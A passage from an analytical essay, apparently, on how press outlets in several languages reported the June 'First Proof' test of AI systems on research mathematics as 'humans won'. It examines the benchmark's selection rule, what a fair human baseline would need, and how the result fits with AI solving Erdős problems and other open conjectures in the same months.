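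The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which Johnson disclosed next to Bubeck's first remarks in her article. The disclosure seems to be routine, since an August story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about mathematicians and an OpenAI summit included the same sentence. Little in the article suggests that the partnership made the coverage friendlier. Johnson described companies that "trumpet successes" while their tools perform unevenly for mathematicians, and she quoted Hairer's complaint that AI does not write "in an honest way". The figure of seven out of ten came from the organizers, who had highlighted it in their own report.

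### Why the three reports sound so different

| | Scientific American | Nature | The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score given | Six or seven, for the best system | Six, for the best system | Seven, for all four combined |
| Comparison in the headline | A school grade | Human mathematicians | Centuries of human mathematics |
| New proof of Problem 5 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
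| May Erdős result | Linked, but not described | Described briefly | Described at length |
| Links to AI companies | Donations to First Proof | Not mentioned | The Post's own partnership |

The choice of score explains little of the difference in framing. Nature could have led with seven out of ten and kept its headline, because the contributors had solved all ten. Scientific American's C– and the Post's "passing grade" both treat the result as a school grade and, if ProofCouncil gets credit for Problem 6, are based on the same score. Scientific American used the grade in its headline to show how far AI was from full marks, while the Post used it in its article to show that AI had passed.

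The headlines differed mainly because the outlets compared AI's score with different things. Any score below ten is a defeat compared with people who had already solved every problem, while six or seven is startling compared with what AI could do a few years earlier. Each reporter included facts, missing from the headlines, that would have supported another outlet's headline: Howlett wrote that AI's peak performance was still rising, Castelvecchi reported the Erdős result, and Johnson described solutions that "were just failures".

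Neither Howlett nor Castelvecchi compared public models' results in February and June, which would have been more informative. Johnson gave Williams's estimate that AI had solved six to eight problems in February, but that figure includes unreleased company systems, at least one of which had some human help. It therefore can't be compared directly with the seven solved in June, though the two figures side by side suggest no progress.

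Public models improved substantially. In February they had solved three problems between them, while in June ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved five and ProofCouncil solved six. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two sets of problems were different, but the June set was probably harder. Its human proofs could be longer, and newer models had already failed on every problem in it.

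## How did the result become "humans won"?

Castelvecchi's headline in Nature already described humans as outperforming AI. Over the next six days, outlets in at least five languages retold the story, and several presented the comparison as a contest with a winner. The outlets kept most of the basic facts but changed the meaning of a few statements, and none that worked from the Nature article added what Castelvecchi had left out.

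### Who retold the story?

A Chinese version came first. Wang Fang (2026) summarized the Nature article for the newspaper China Science Daily in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, and the news site ScienceNet published the summary on 14 June. The web portal Sina (2026) reposted it under the same headline seven hours later.

The Indian news channel WION followed on about 15 June. Two days later, ForUA's Ukrainian article *Штучний інтелект поступився людям у математичному тесті* (2026) linked to a web address that contains WION's headline and ends in a number that, read as a timestamp, gives the 15 June date. That article and AOinform's Russian-language *Искусственный интеллект уступил людям в самом строгом математическом тесте* (2026) both credit WION, and they are so alike that they probably show quite well what WION had written.

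*AI Fails Research-Level Math Test Designed To Stop Cheating* (Misra, 2026) appeared on the website BreezyScroll on 16 June, and Husain's Gulf News article followed the next day. Al Bayan, a second Dubai newspaper, published *علماء الرياضيات «يهزمون» الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) at 00:05 on 18 June. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, had meanwhile given the results one line in its news feed, Aperiodical Maths News (2026).

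| Outlet | Date | Headline | Stated source | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceNet | 14 June | "Results of the strictest math test are out: AI is inferior to humans" (translated) | Nature | Four unsolved problems instead of three |
| Aperiodical Maths News | 15 June | None | None | Shortened to one line, with no winner |
| WION | About 15 June | Four AI models "fail math test they could not cheat on" and "humans score a perfect 10" | Not known | A human score |
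| BreezyScroll | 16 June | "AI Fails Research-Level Math Test Designed To Stop Cheating" | "A newly published study" | A "human benchmark" |
| Gulf News | 17 June | On social media, "humans won"; on the page, AI "fails to match top mathematicians" | Nature | No AI score, and a wrong reason for the absence of two systems |
| Al Bayan | 18 June | "Mathematicians 'defeat' artificial intelligence" (translated) | Russia Today | No AI score, and a claim that AI lacks intuition |

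Most of these versions seem to go back to Castelvecchi's article in Nature. Wang and Husain named Nature as their source. Misra and Al Bayan did not, but both repeated Castelvecchi's miscount of ten contributors. Misra and Wang also repeated the unsupported ranking of UCLA above OpenAI. WION probably drew on Nature too, directly or through another report. ForUA and AOinform both gave Nature's count of six solved problems and, like Castelvecchi, mentioned the team from Zurich but not its partners in Aarhus.

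The agreement among these outlets, which published in five languages, is weak evidence that their reading was right, because the reports may all repeat one journalist's reading of the results with variations. It is also unclear how many people saw them. ForUA listed its article first among the popular ones on its site, but that gives little indication of the total.

### How did ten solved problems become a perfect score?

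Castelvecchi had presented the use of solved but unpublished problems mainly as a safeguard against contamination. In the later versions, the contributors' own solutions became the humans' result in a contest against AI.

The change is clearest in ForUA and AOinform, which both reported that the best system had solved only six of the ten problems. They then reasoned that human expertise must still be stronger on new research problems, because professional mathematicians had already solved all ten. WION's headline expressed that inference as a number, the "perfect 10".

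Misra's article uses the phrase "the human benchmark of 10 out of 10" in a sentence recommending a chart of each team's score beside the human one. The sentence reads like an editing note that nobody removed. The rest of the article is more careful and says several times that the mathematicians had solved the problems earlier. But a reader who saw such a chart would reasonably assume that people had sat the test. No person attempted all ten problems, and the perfect 10 combines the work of 17 people who were each responsible for one.

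Press coverage also changed the AI side of the comparison. WION and Misra both used the word "fail" in their headlines, although First Proof had set no pass mark for a system's total. The closest Misra came to a standard was saying that no system had achieved a perfect score. By that measure, both ProofCouncil, with six passes, and Princeton's Momus, with one, failed.

WION's phrase "four AI models" adds to the impression of an overwhelming defeat, but three of the four systems shared a base model. Failures by four separate models would have been somewhat stronger evidence about AI in general.

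ForUA, AOinform, ScienceNet and BreezyScroll at least reported the AI score of six out of ten, so readers could judge whether it deserved the headline. Gulf News and Al Bayan gave no AI score. Husain wrote that the results were clear and that "not one model matched the standard of a top human mathematician". A reader could easily have concluded that the systems had solved one or two problems, or none. Leaving out the score therefore seems to me a worse fault than calling it a failure.

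Gulf News also used a stronger headline on social media than on the page. The page headline, that AI "fails to match top mathematicians", stays close to what Castelvecchi wrote. The social media version turned AI's shortfall into a human victory, and Husain returned to the idea of a contest in the article's last sentence, writing that "the humans are still winning". The social media post gave no hint that the humans had finished their work before the test began.

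Al Bayan put the verb "defeat" in quotation marks, which may signal that it is not literal. But its opening sentence set a higher bar for AI than Nature had. Castelvecchi wrote in Nature that the systems had not lived up to the skills of top mathematicians, while Al Bayan wrote that they had failed to surpass mathematical experts.

### Why were Aletheia and Mythos missing?

Castelvecchi had correctly attributed the absence of Aletheia and the full Claude Mythos to the rule on public models. In Gulf News, Husain instead connected their absence to human help, writing that First Proof "required that no human assistance could be independently verified or ruled out". Taken literally, this means that nobody may check for human help, which makes no sense as a rule.

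Husain's sentence seems to merge two passages in Nature. Castelvecchi wrote that in February there was no way to check whether people had helped the AI systems. Two paragraphs later, he described the June rule on public availability and named the two systems it excluded. Husain's sentence links the February problem to the June exclusions.

Of the factual errors in these reports, this one probably distorted the result the most. Readers given the correct reason would learn that the companies had systems the test did not cover, so a headline about "AI" should refer only to AI that the public could use in late May. Husain described Mythos as unreleased, but didn't say or suggest that this was why it was missing from the test. The incorrect reason also suggests that Google and Anthropic could not show that their systems worked without people, which First Proof's June rules did not imply.

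The other outlets handled this better. Wang, Misra, ForUA and AOinform all reported that only public models could enter, and Misra correctly gave this as the reason for both absences. But none of them mentioned Kevin Barreto's wish to see internal models tested, which Castelvecchi included at the end and which shows readers why the rule matters.

### Did the organizers deliver a verdict?

According to ForUA and AOinform, the First Proof team said AI was still far from being able to check proofs reliably or work as a full research assistant. Castelvecchi had instead reported the team as saying that future rounds of the test could help researchers judge how useful AI might be for such jobs.

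A plan for later measurement had thus been reported as a negative finding from the organizers. Both articles word the claim in much the same way, so it was probably in WION's story. Misra similarly writes that "researchers" say AI has significant limitations as an autonomous mathematician.

The report by Abouzaid and colleagues supports a cautious view of AI as a research assistant, though they also rated some of the solutions as essentially publishable. But the June test could not have shown whether AI can reliably check other people's proofs, because the systems had to write proofs and human referees checked them.

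Citing Russia Today, Al Bayan made a different addition, that the models "lack mathematical intuition". This does not appear in Nature's article. The closest statement there is Johannes Schmitt's comment that the systems were missing one unexpected idea on some problems. The word "intuition" turns this observation about particular proofs into a claim about a general defect, which First Proof had no way of measuring.

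### Smaller changes

Wang's summary is the most faithful of the longer retellings. It includes Schmitt's explanation of the failures and, unlike the others, Lauren Williams's doubt that the unsolved problems were harder than the rest. Its headline is roughly as strong as Nature's. Its one clear mistake is saying that four problems went unsolved by every system, where Castelvecchi had correctly written three. ProofCouncil failed to solve four, but two other systems solved one of those, Problem 6.

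As the story spread, the emphasis also shifted from how carefully the test was run to how hard it was. Castelvecchi called it the "most scrupulous" maths test AI had undergone, praising how First Proof ran it. Wang's headline has a word closer to "strictest" or "harshest", and the later Gulf News headline had "the world's hardest maths test". (Scientific American had used "hardest" on 10 June, so that word did not have to come from Nature.) A carefully run test need not be hard, and although these problems were, the organizers chose among the candidates partly to balance difficulty and novelty, rather than simply taking the hardest.

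Some reports also overstated how well the test prevented cheating. Castelvecchi wrote that using unpublished problems reduced the risk of models repeating what they had learned in training. Wang wrote that it prevented this, and AOinform wrote that the systems could not "copy". That is nearly true of the exact answers, but the models could still copy from related work, as the solutions to Problem 2 show. Wang described that copying near the end of the same article. Misra wrote that success "depended entirely on reasoning ability", but Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results.

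Some of the distortion came from what Nature omitted. None of the retellings mentioned ProofCouncil's new argument for Problem 5, which took a route that the problem's authors had not taken. Misra could therefore conclude that human mathematicians hold the edge "where originality matters most" without having to account for that argument.

### Reports without a winner

Even a very short summary could avoid declaring a victory. Aperiodical Maths News wrote that "AI showed some progress, humans solved all problems". This still puts the two side by side as if both were results of the test, and a hurried reader might well think they were. But it credits the AI systems with some progress and doesn't call their score a failure.

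Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests AI on unpublished mathematics problems*, an undated summary on a digital policy site, draws on First Proof's own results rather than on Nature. It reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one correct solution, and it mentions the new argument for Problem 5 and the referees' praise for its originality. It also covers the failure on Problem 4 and the systems' trouble with the most difficult steps. The summary gives no human score and names no winner, although it is only a few paragraphs long and its author had no interviews to draw on.

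## Did humans and AI compete in this test?

No human took the test alongside the four AI systems. First Proof accepted a problem only if its contributor had already solved it, which guaranteed the humans' "perfect 10" however good or bad they were at research.

### How the selection rule gives humans full marks

Abouzaid and colleagues asked for a complete proof with each problem, which excluded problems that contributors had tried and failed to solve. They did not ask any contributor to try the other nine problems.

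Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group of specialists works on 25 problems over several years and solves 10. A tester then gives only those 10 to an AI system, which solves 6. If this is reported as a contest, the humans win 10–6. The specialists solved 40% of the problems they tried, but the score would have been the same if they had started with 12 problems or with 500.

The AI system never sees the other 15 problems, so its total out of 25 could be anything from 6 to 21, and the test gives no way to narrow that range. The specialists' total is 10. They are ahead if the AI system would have solved fewer than four of the other 15 problems, level if it would have solved four, and behind if it would have solved five or more.

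Problems that defeat specialists are probably harder for AI too, so the low end is more likely, though zero isn't a safe guess. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* tested OpenAI models newer than those in the June test on a random sample of 200 conjectures apparently posed but not settled in recent papers. The models proposed a proof or a counterexample for 125, and an AI reviewer accepted 84% of the proposals. No expert graded the answers, and some counterexamples exploited loose wording. One was the trivial group, which has a single element and was presumably meant to be excluded. The true success rate is therefore lower, perhaps much lower, but some of the answers were at least moderately novel.

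FrontierMath Erdős used the opposite selection rule. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so the human score was zero from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%. By the reasoning of the June headlines, AI beat humans on that test, but the score mainly reflects how hard the problems are.

Adamczewski and Bloom also complain about AI companies that announce the problems their models have solved without disclosing how many they tried. They call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". The humans' ten in First Proof is also a count of problems solved, without a count of problems tried.

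The rule can't produce a human score, but it is still useful for testing AI because it guarantees that every problem can be solved and gives the organizers some idea of how difficult each one is. First Proof kept it for the October round, according to *From Solvers to Research*.

Even as a count of finished human solutions, ten is slightly too high, because the solution to Problem 3 was only partial. The human solutions also had an easier review. Before the test, one expert read each solution for correctness and clarity, and the contributors revised some in response. The AI systems had no chance to fix problems that referees found.

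### What did the screening do to the score?

The April screening checked that a model could understand each candidate problem but could not easily solve it. Weaker public models had failed on all ten problems in the final set, and the organizers had dropped two other candidates.

This lowers the AI scores and further biases any comparison with people against AI, because the ten problems were now ones that humans had solved and current AI models had not.

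The effect may be small, though. Suppose the organizers had kept the two dropped problems and every system had solved both. ProofCouncil would then have passed 8 of 12, or 67% instead of 60%, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have passed 7 of 12, or 58% instead of 50%. The screen was also fairly weak. Half an hour an attempt is short compared with the 24 hours that each system later had for its run, and Gilbert recalls that the screening models could not search the web. (She adds that the participants discussed whether models actually produced more correct proofs without it, so this may not have held them back.)

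Less visible choices could have mattered more. The organizers had room to choose, since Gilbert puts the number of candidates at around 20. Her own problem mixed probability and graph theory, and in April the models struggled with one step of it. By June, OpenAI had announced so many results in combinatorics that she expected AI to manage that step easily. Her problem went into the separate set that First Proof released for the public to try. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the organizers were balancing fields, locations, difficulty and novelty, so her expectation may not have affected where her problem went. But if they did tend to move problems that AI seemed likely to solve out of the graded set, the ten that remained were harder for AI than the two dropped candidates suggest.

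Other parts of the selection helped the AI systems. The eight-page limit ruled out long arguments, and a problem had to be short enough to state on its own. Mathematicians ordinarily work on many questions that meet neither condition. It is hard to say whether the ten problems were unusually easy or hard for AI compared with research as a whole.

### Months of work, or $11

The contributors wrote a statement about each problem before the test, and for five of the ten they said how long their own work had taken. The costs below are for the cheapest AI run that passed.

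| Problem | Time the authors reported | Systems that passed | Cheapest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours | 4 | $13 |
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | 3 | $13 |
| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 | None |
| 5. Random heat equation | 4–5 weeks | 1 | $313 |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | 2 | $11 |

The time people spent on a problem is a poor guide to how AI did on it. Problem 6 took people by far the longest, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for about $11. Larry Guth spent the equivalent of three or four full days on Problem 4, but none of the four systems solved it, at a total cost of $1,248.

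The outcome of a real contest would have depended on the time limit. At the pace they reported, the authors would have finished only Problem 7 of these five within the AI systems' 24-hour limit. The AI systems together solved four. Given six months, the authors would have solved all five.

That calculation is unfair to the authors, because their time includes work the AI systems never had to do. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy were pursuing a larger question, the Neumann–Zagier conjecture. They proved a special case in the summer of 2020 and came back to it in the fall of 2023, when they realized they could prove something stronger. Problem 6 is part of what they found. The AI systems received it as a finished statement with an instruction to prove it. Problems 2, 4 and 10 also revealed which way the answer went, which a researcher usually doesn't know. Sucharit Sarkar and his coauthors spent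 two or three hours on Problem 7 trying to prove something false.

The dollar figures are also incomplete because they exclude the cost of training the models and, in at least one case, substantial human work that the model relied on. ChatGPT's pass on Problem 2 cost $12, but it used an argument that Richard Schwartz had found after working on the original question off and on for about four years. Schwartz thought that someone who did not know his solution might need years for the First Proof version too.

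### The Olympiad had contestants

A year earlier, the news agency AFP had used much the same headline with far better evidence. Its story of 22 July 2025, which SpaceDaily ran as *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), covered the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for people under 20. The 641 students, from 112 countries, faced six problems worth 42 points in total. Five students scored 42, while Google's and OpenAI's models each scored 35 on the same problems.

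Hundreds of people had sat the paper, so a reader could ask which humans had beaten AI. Only about 10% of the students won gold medals, and 35 points was enough for gold, so both models had outscored roughly nine students in ten. "Humans beat AI" was true only of the best few contestants. First Proof has no spread of human scores, so its readers cannot make this distinction.

The Olympiad had reliable scores for its human contestants but doubtful ones for AI. Its president said that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models. First Proof ran the AI systems itself and logged what they did, so its AI scores were reliable, but it had no scores for humans.

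### The best case for the headlines

The headlines can reasonably be defended. The selection rule guaranteed that humans would have ten solutions, but it did not prevent an AI system from getting ten as well. Specialists had produced correct proofs for all ten problems (counting the partial answer to Problem 3), while the best AI system passed six and all four systems together left three unsolved.

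The public AI systems of late May could not solve three of the ten problems. That is evidence against some people's claim that AI could already prove whatever specialists can. Gulf News wrote that humans "still have the upper hand" in research mathematics, which was correct in a narrow sense, because a mathematician who needed a proof for one of those three problems in early June would have had to ask a person.

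But this defense supports "AI fell short of ten" much better than it supports "humans won". An AI system could have beaten the authors only on Problem 3, where a full answer would have gone beyond what they could prove. On the other nine problems, the best an AI system could do was draw, so a human win there is no evidence of how good the humans are.

The comparison also sets the combined score of people from ten different specialties, which is ten, against the scores of individual AI systems. ProofCouncil's six passes came from six different areas of mathematics, in a single run of under 23 hours, and there is no reason to think that any one contributor could have matched that. A lattice theorist, for example, would probably make no progress on the random heat equation in a day.

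The closest thing to a live human attempt happened by accident during the grading. The referees spent a lot of time trying to prove the unsupported claim in ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, and came up with some ideas but no complete proof. This wasn't a fair trial, because they were there to grade, but it does suggest that experts seeing these problems for the first time would not have solved all ten in two days.

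### What would a fair human baseline need?

A human baseline is the score of people who attempt the same problems under stated conditions. Benchmark designers have collected such scores before. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a 2025 competition at MIT, where about forty strong undergraduates and specialists worked in eight teams. They had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the questions were solved by at least one team. Epoch AI compared them with OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 22%. Because the model scored higher than the average team but lower than the teams combined, a headline could have named either side the winner.

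Epoch AI dropped a planned question because its author was one of the contestants. First Proof's supposed human score is based entirely on people solving questions they wrote themselves.

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar session for its own benchmark, with 25 people in five teams and 79 problems. The teams together solved 50.6% of the problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8%. A team of researchers with PhDs scored below the best undergraduate teams. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, because a few hours of short questions from many fields suits people with contest training. They also found that people tended to skip long problems full of notation, even when these were not especially hard.

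Both sessions lasted four and a half hours, which would be too short for First Proof. Of the five groups of authors who reported their time, only one finished that quickly. A better design would let people work for weeks and record when they solved each problem, so that readers could compare scores after a day, a week and a month. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of puzzles from a programming site, describes the ideal as timing a fixed panel of qualified solvers until they finish every task. That study had to use the five fastest recorded human solvers for each puzzle, which leaves out everyone who was slower or gave up.

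The choice of people matters just as much. The authors needed several days for Problem 1, but a referee thought that an expert who knew the right papers could do it in a few hours. A specialist baseline would need several people per problem who work in the field but have not seen the solution. First Proof found three referees for each problem, so such people exist. A second panel of mathematicians from neighboring fields would score lower, but their results would show whether AI is more help than a colleague outside the specialty.

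People should also be able to read the literature and use ordinary mathematical software, since the AI systems could fetch papers. They should not use AI, though this would be hard to enforce over several weeks of working at home. The Project Euler study warns that some of its recent "human" times may already reflect help from AI. The same referees should grade the human and AI solutions together without knowing which is which, although the odd style of the AI proofs might reveal their source. The organizers would also have to count all failed attempts, because the present figure leaves them out.

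Having specialists attempt the problems would be expensive. Son and colleagues paid each participant $340 for a session of about four and a half hours, or roughly $76 an hour. At that rate, paying three specialists per problem for a 40-hour week would cost about $91,000, compared with $9,116 for all four AI runs. A week would also be too short for some of the problems, judging by how long their authors took.

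When a full human baseline isn't feasible, the people reporting a result can still state clearly what human data they have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, has a checklist they could use. It covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had and the conditions they worked under. If there was no human baseline, the standard calls for an explanation of why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

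For now there are only guesses about how people would do. After the February round, OpenAI suggested that an academic department with substantial expertise in the right areas could conceivably solve many of that round's ten problems in a week, but nobody has tried it. If the same were true of the June problems, such a department would probably score below ten but might still beat ProofCouncil's six.

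## How does the result fit with AI solving open problems in the same months?

On 20 May, three weeks before the June headlines, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. People had tried and failed to settle it for 80 years. Scientific American published *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* the next day, and gave AI a C– 20 days after that.

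The two stories don't conflict. They describe different AI systems, and the people behind them chose their problems in very different ways.

### The unit distance problem

The problem is to find how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12, as Scientific American illustrated. For five points the maximum is seven, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. The exact maximum soon becomes too complicated to find, so mathematicians study how fast it grows with the number of points, *n*.

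A square grid with unit spacing has about 2*n* pairs. Erdős got more by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal distances also equal 1. If neighboring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point in the middle of the grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 1. Four are five steps away along a row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². By choosing the spacing carefully for each *n*, Erdős got *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*.

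Erdős conjectured that no faster kind of growth is possible, meaning that for some constant *C* the maximum is at most *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for every large *n*. The best proven upper limit is far higher, at roughly *n*^(4/3), and its exponent has not improved since 1984. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the AI result, Thomas Bloom recounts that Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and that he had raised the prize to $500 by 1995.

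OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that, for some fixed number δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many *n* for which some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. This contradicts Erdős's conjecture because *C*/log log *n* eventually falls below δ, however large *C* is. The original proof gave no value for δ, but *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) showed that it can be 0.014. The true exponent could still be anywhere from about 1.014 to 1.333.

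The new arrangements have more unit distances than a square grid only when the number of points, *n*, is enormous. Understanding AI built a small arrangement along similar lines, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances. A square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

### How the counterexample works

In Erdős's grid, a point *a* steps across and *b* steps up from another is at distance √(*a*² + *b*²) from it, so the number of grid points at a given distance depends on how many ways the square of that distance can be written as a sum of two squares. Numbers with many prime factors of the right kind have many such sums. In algebraic terms, the grid points are the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1.

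OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, in which each number has a whole list of complex coordinates. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Fix a set of primes, and choose number systems of higher and higher dimension in which each of those primes breaks up into as many factors as possible.
2. Combine the factors to make a large supply of numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value exactly 1.
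3. Take a lattice (a regular grid in a high-dimensional space) that contains all these numbers, and keep only the lattice points inside a bounded region. If the region is well placed, a great many pairs of points differ by one of the numbers with absolute value 1.
4. Throw away all but one of the coordinates. A single complex coordinate is a point in the plane, so the result is a flat set of points, and each of those pairs is exactly one unit apart.

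The hard part is showing that there are suitable number systems in which other quantities don't grow fast enough to cancel the gain. The model used infinite class field towers to show this, a construction number theorists already knew well.

A person trying to generalize Erdős's grid would more naturally pick one larger number system and let the set of primes grow. Will Sawin of Princeton explains in the companion paper that this only gives Erdős's bound again, whichever system one picks, which gives no reason to think bigger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size, and failed. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the size increase, but that seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

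People contributed very little to the discovery. OpenAI says that another AI system wrote the problem statement given to the model, and that an AI grading pipeline judged the answer likely to be correct before any human examined it carefully. The prompt asked for either a proof or a disproof and ruled out partial progress. OpenAI published the prompt and the model's original answer, but outsiders saw only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. People did much more afterwards, when they checked the proof, found that one prime was enough where the model had used many, and cut the argument to a few pages.

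### How impressive was it?

OpenAI asked for the comments in the companion paper, but the nine mathematicians who wrote it do not seem to be promoting the company. Noga Alon of Princeton, a leading figure in combinatorics, was the most enthusiastic. He called the solution "an outstanding achievement" and wrote that AI had done what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do.

Bloom, who works at the University of Manchester and runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, was surprised and impressed, but slightly less so when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it extended Erdős's own grid. Proving Erdős right would probably have required powerful new geometric tools. Finding the counterexample required an unlikely combination: a good mathematician who spent serious time on the problem, tried to disprove what Erdős believed, expected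 other number systems to help, and knew enough class field theory to complete the argument.

The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He felt "a big relief" the next morning when he heard it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

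Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. Nobody can test this now, and Tsimerman's failed attempt counts a little against it. But Wood also pointed out that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. This may matter more, because the model worked on something that looked like a waste of an expert's time.

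### Other open problems from April to July

The amateur in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* is Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics who used a ChatGPT Pro subscription. The problem, apparently number 1196 in Bloom's catalog, concerns the possible size of primitive sets, collections of whole numbers such as {2, 5, 9, 21} in which none divides another. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, cited the solution as a case where mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original "thought" in a model's output.

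According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Price asks a chatbot for a solution, gives the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until the solution seems to work. Price is doing by hand what a harness automates. Price admits to not knowing enough mathematics to verify the results, so Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge student who wanted First Proof to test internal models, helps find mathematicians who can. The May paper on problem 1196 lists both as authors, alongside established mathematicians such as Terence Tao of UCLA.

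Google DeepMind published the results of a much larger search in the same week as OpenAI's announcement. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent settled nine of the 353 statements it tried from Bloom's catalog. One of the nine, open since 1996, concerned sums of a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

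The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had already translated the Erdős problems into Lean, and experts confirmed that each solved statement matched the original question. Even so, Adamczewski and Bloom count only four whole Erdős problems among the nine statements as unambiguously resolved, because some of the other statements were parts or variants of a problem.

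AI settled two famous conjectures in July, after First Proof had finished its test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network of dots and lines where no single line is the only link between two parts, some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, people only had to tell the model not to give up. OpenAI timed the announcement to coincide with the model's full public release.

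On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, who works at both Anthropic and Harvard, announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if polynomial formulas define a map and a certain determinant (which measures how the map stretches space near each point) is a nonzero constant, then polynomial formulas can also undo the map. The counterexample is a map of three-dimensional space. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, Alpöge thanked a friend in the post for asking about the conjecture and "Fable" for working during the World Cup final. These thanks don't show how much Alpöge, a professional number theorist, had guided the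 model.

### How both kinds of news can be true

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI used a better model in May than it entered in First Proof. It solved the unit distance problem with an internal model, and First Proof allowed only public ones. This is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, because public models were solving open problems too. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that most of the new solutions to Erdős problems before the unit distance result had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots.

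The unit distance result may even have been within reach of public models. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, soon got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports running a harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the harness had produced a 22-page draft built around the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. Princeton's Momus, which also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed one of the ten First Proof problems in June.

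Both later attempts had an advantage, though, because the people who set them up knew that the problem had been solved, and how. Even a small hint can help a lot. Gowers notes that "look for a counterexample" is very short but would have overturned what most experts believed.

A bigger part of the explanation is how people choose which results to report. OpenAI says that it tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but doesn't say how many there were or how the model did on the rest. DeepMind did give its total, and its agent solved nine of 353 problems, or 2.5%. If an agent had that same chance on every problem of this kind and tried 353, it would solve about nine, and its makers would have nine successes to announce. If the same agent tried only ten, there would be a 77% chance that it would solve none.

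The number of attempts matters in the same way. First Proof gave each system one run. Understanding AI points out that a chart from OpenAI shows the company's model solving the unit distance problem only about half the time, even with the largest budget. At that rate, five runs would include at least one success about 97% of the time.

Costs are harder to compare because DeepMind's figure covers only the problems it solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues put it at a few hundred dollars for each one, which leaves out the searches on the other 344 statements, each of which could run to 3,000 rounds before the team stopped it. ProofCouncil's average in June was about $319 for each problem tried.

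The announced successes don't measure reliability, because a company can discard its wrong answers before anyone sees them. Wood made the same point about the unit distance proof, which "does not show us all the times" that AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. In DeepMind's earlier sweep of Bloom's catalog, which it reported in January, only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions that the team graded were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

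When these systems fail on open problems, they also fail much as they did in June. In a sample of their agent's best unsuccessful attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that it often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. In several cases it relied on supposedly published results that did not exist. ChatGPT did both at once on First Proof's Problem 4. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, whereas First Proof's referees had to find the gap themselves.

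In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed the weaknesses of announced results: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human help and overlap with existing literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add the lack of comparison between models. The two results differ considerably on these points.

| | OpenAI's unit distance result | First Proof's second batch |
|---|---|---|
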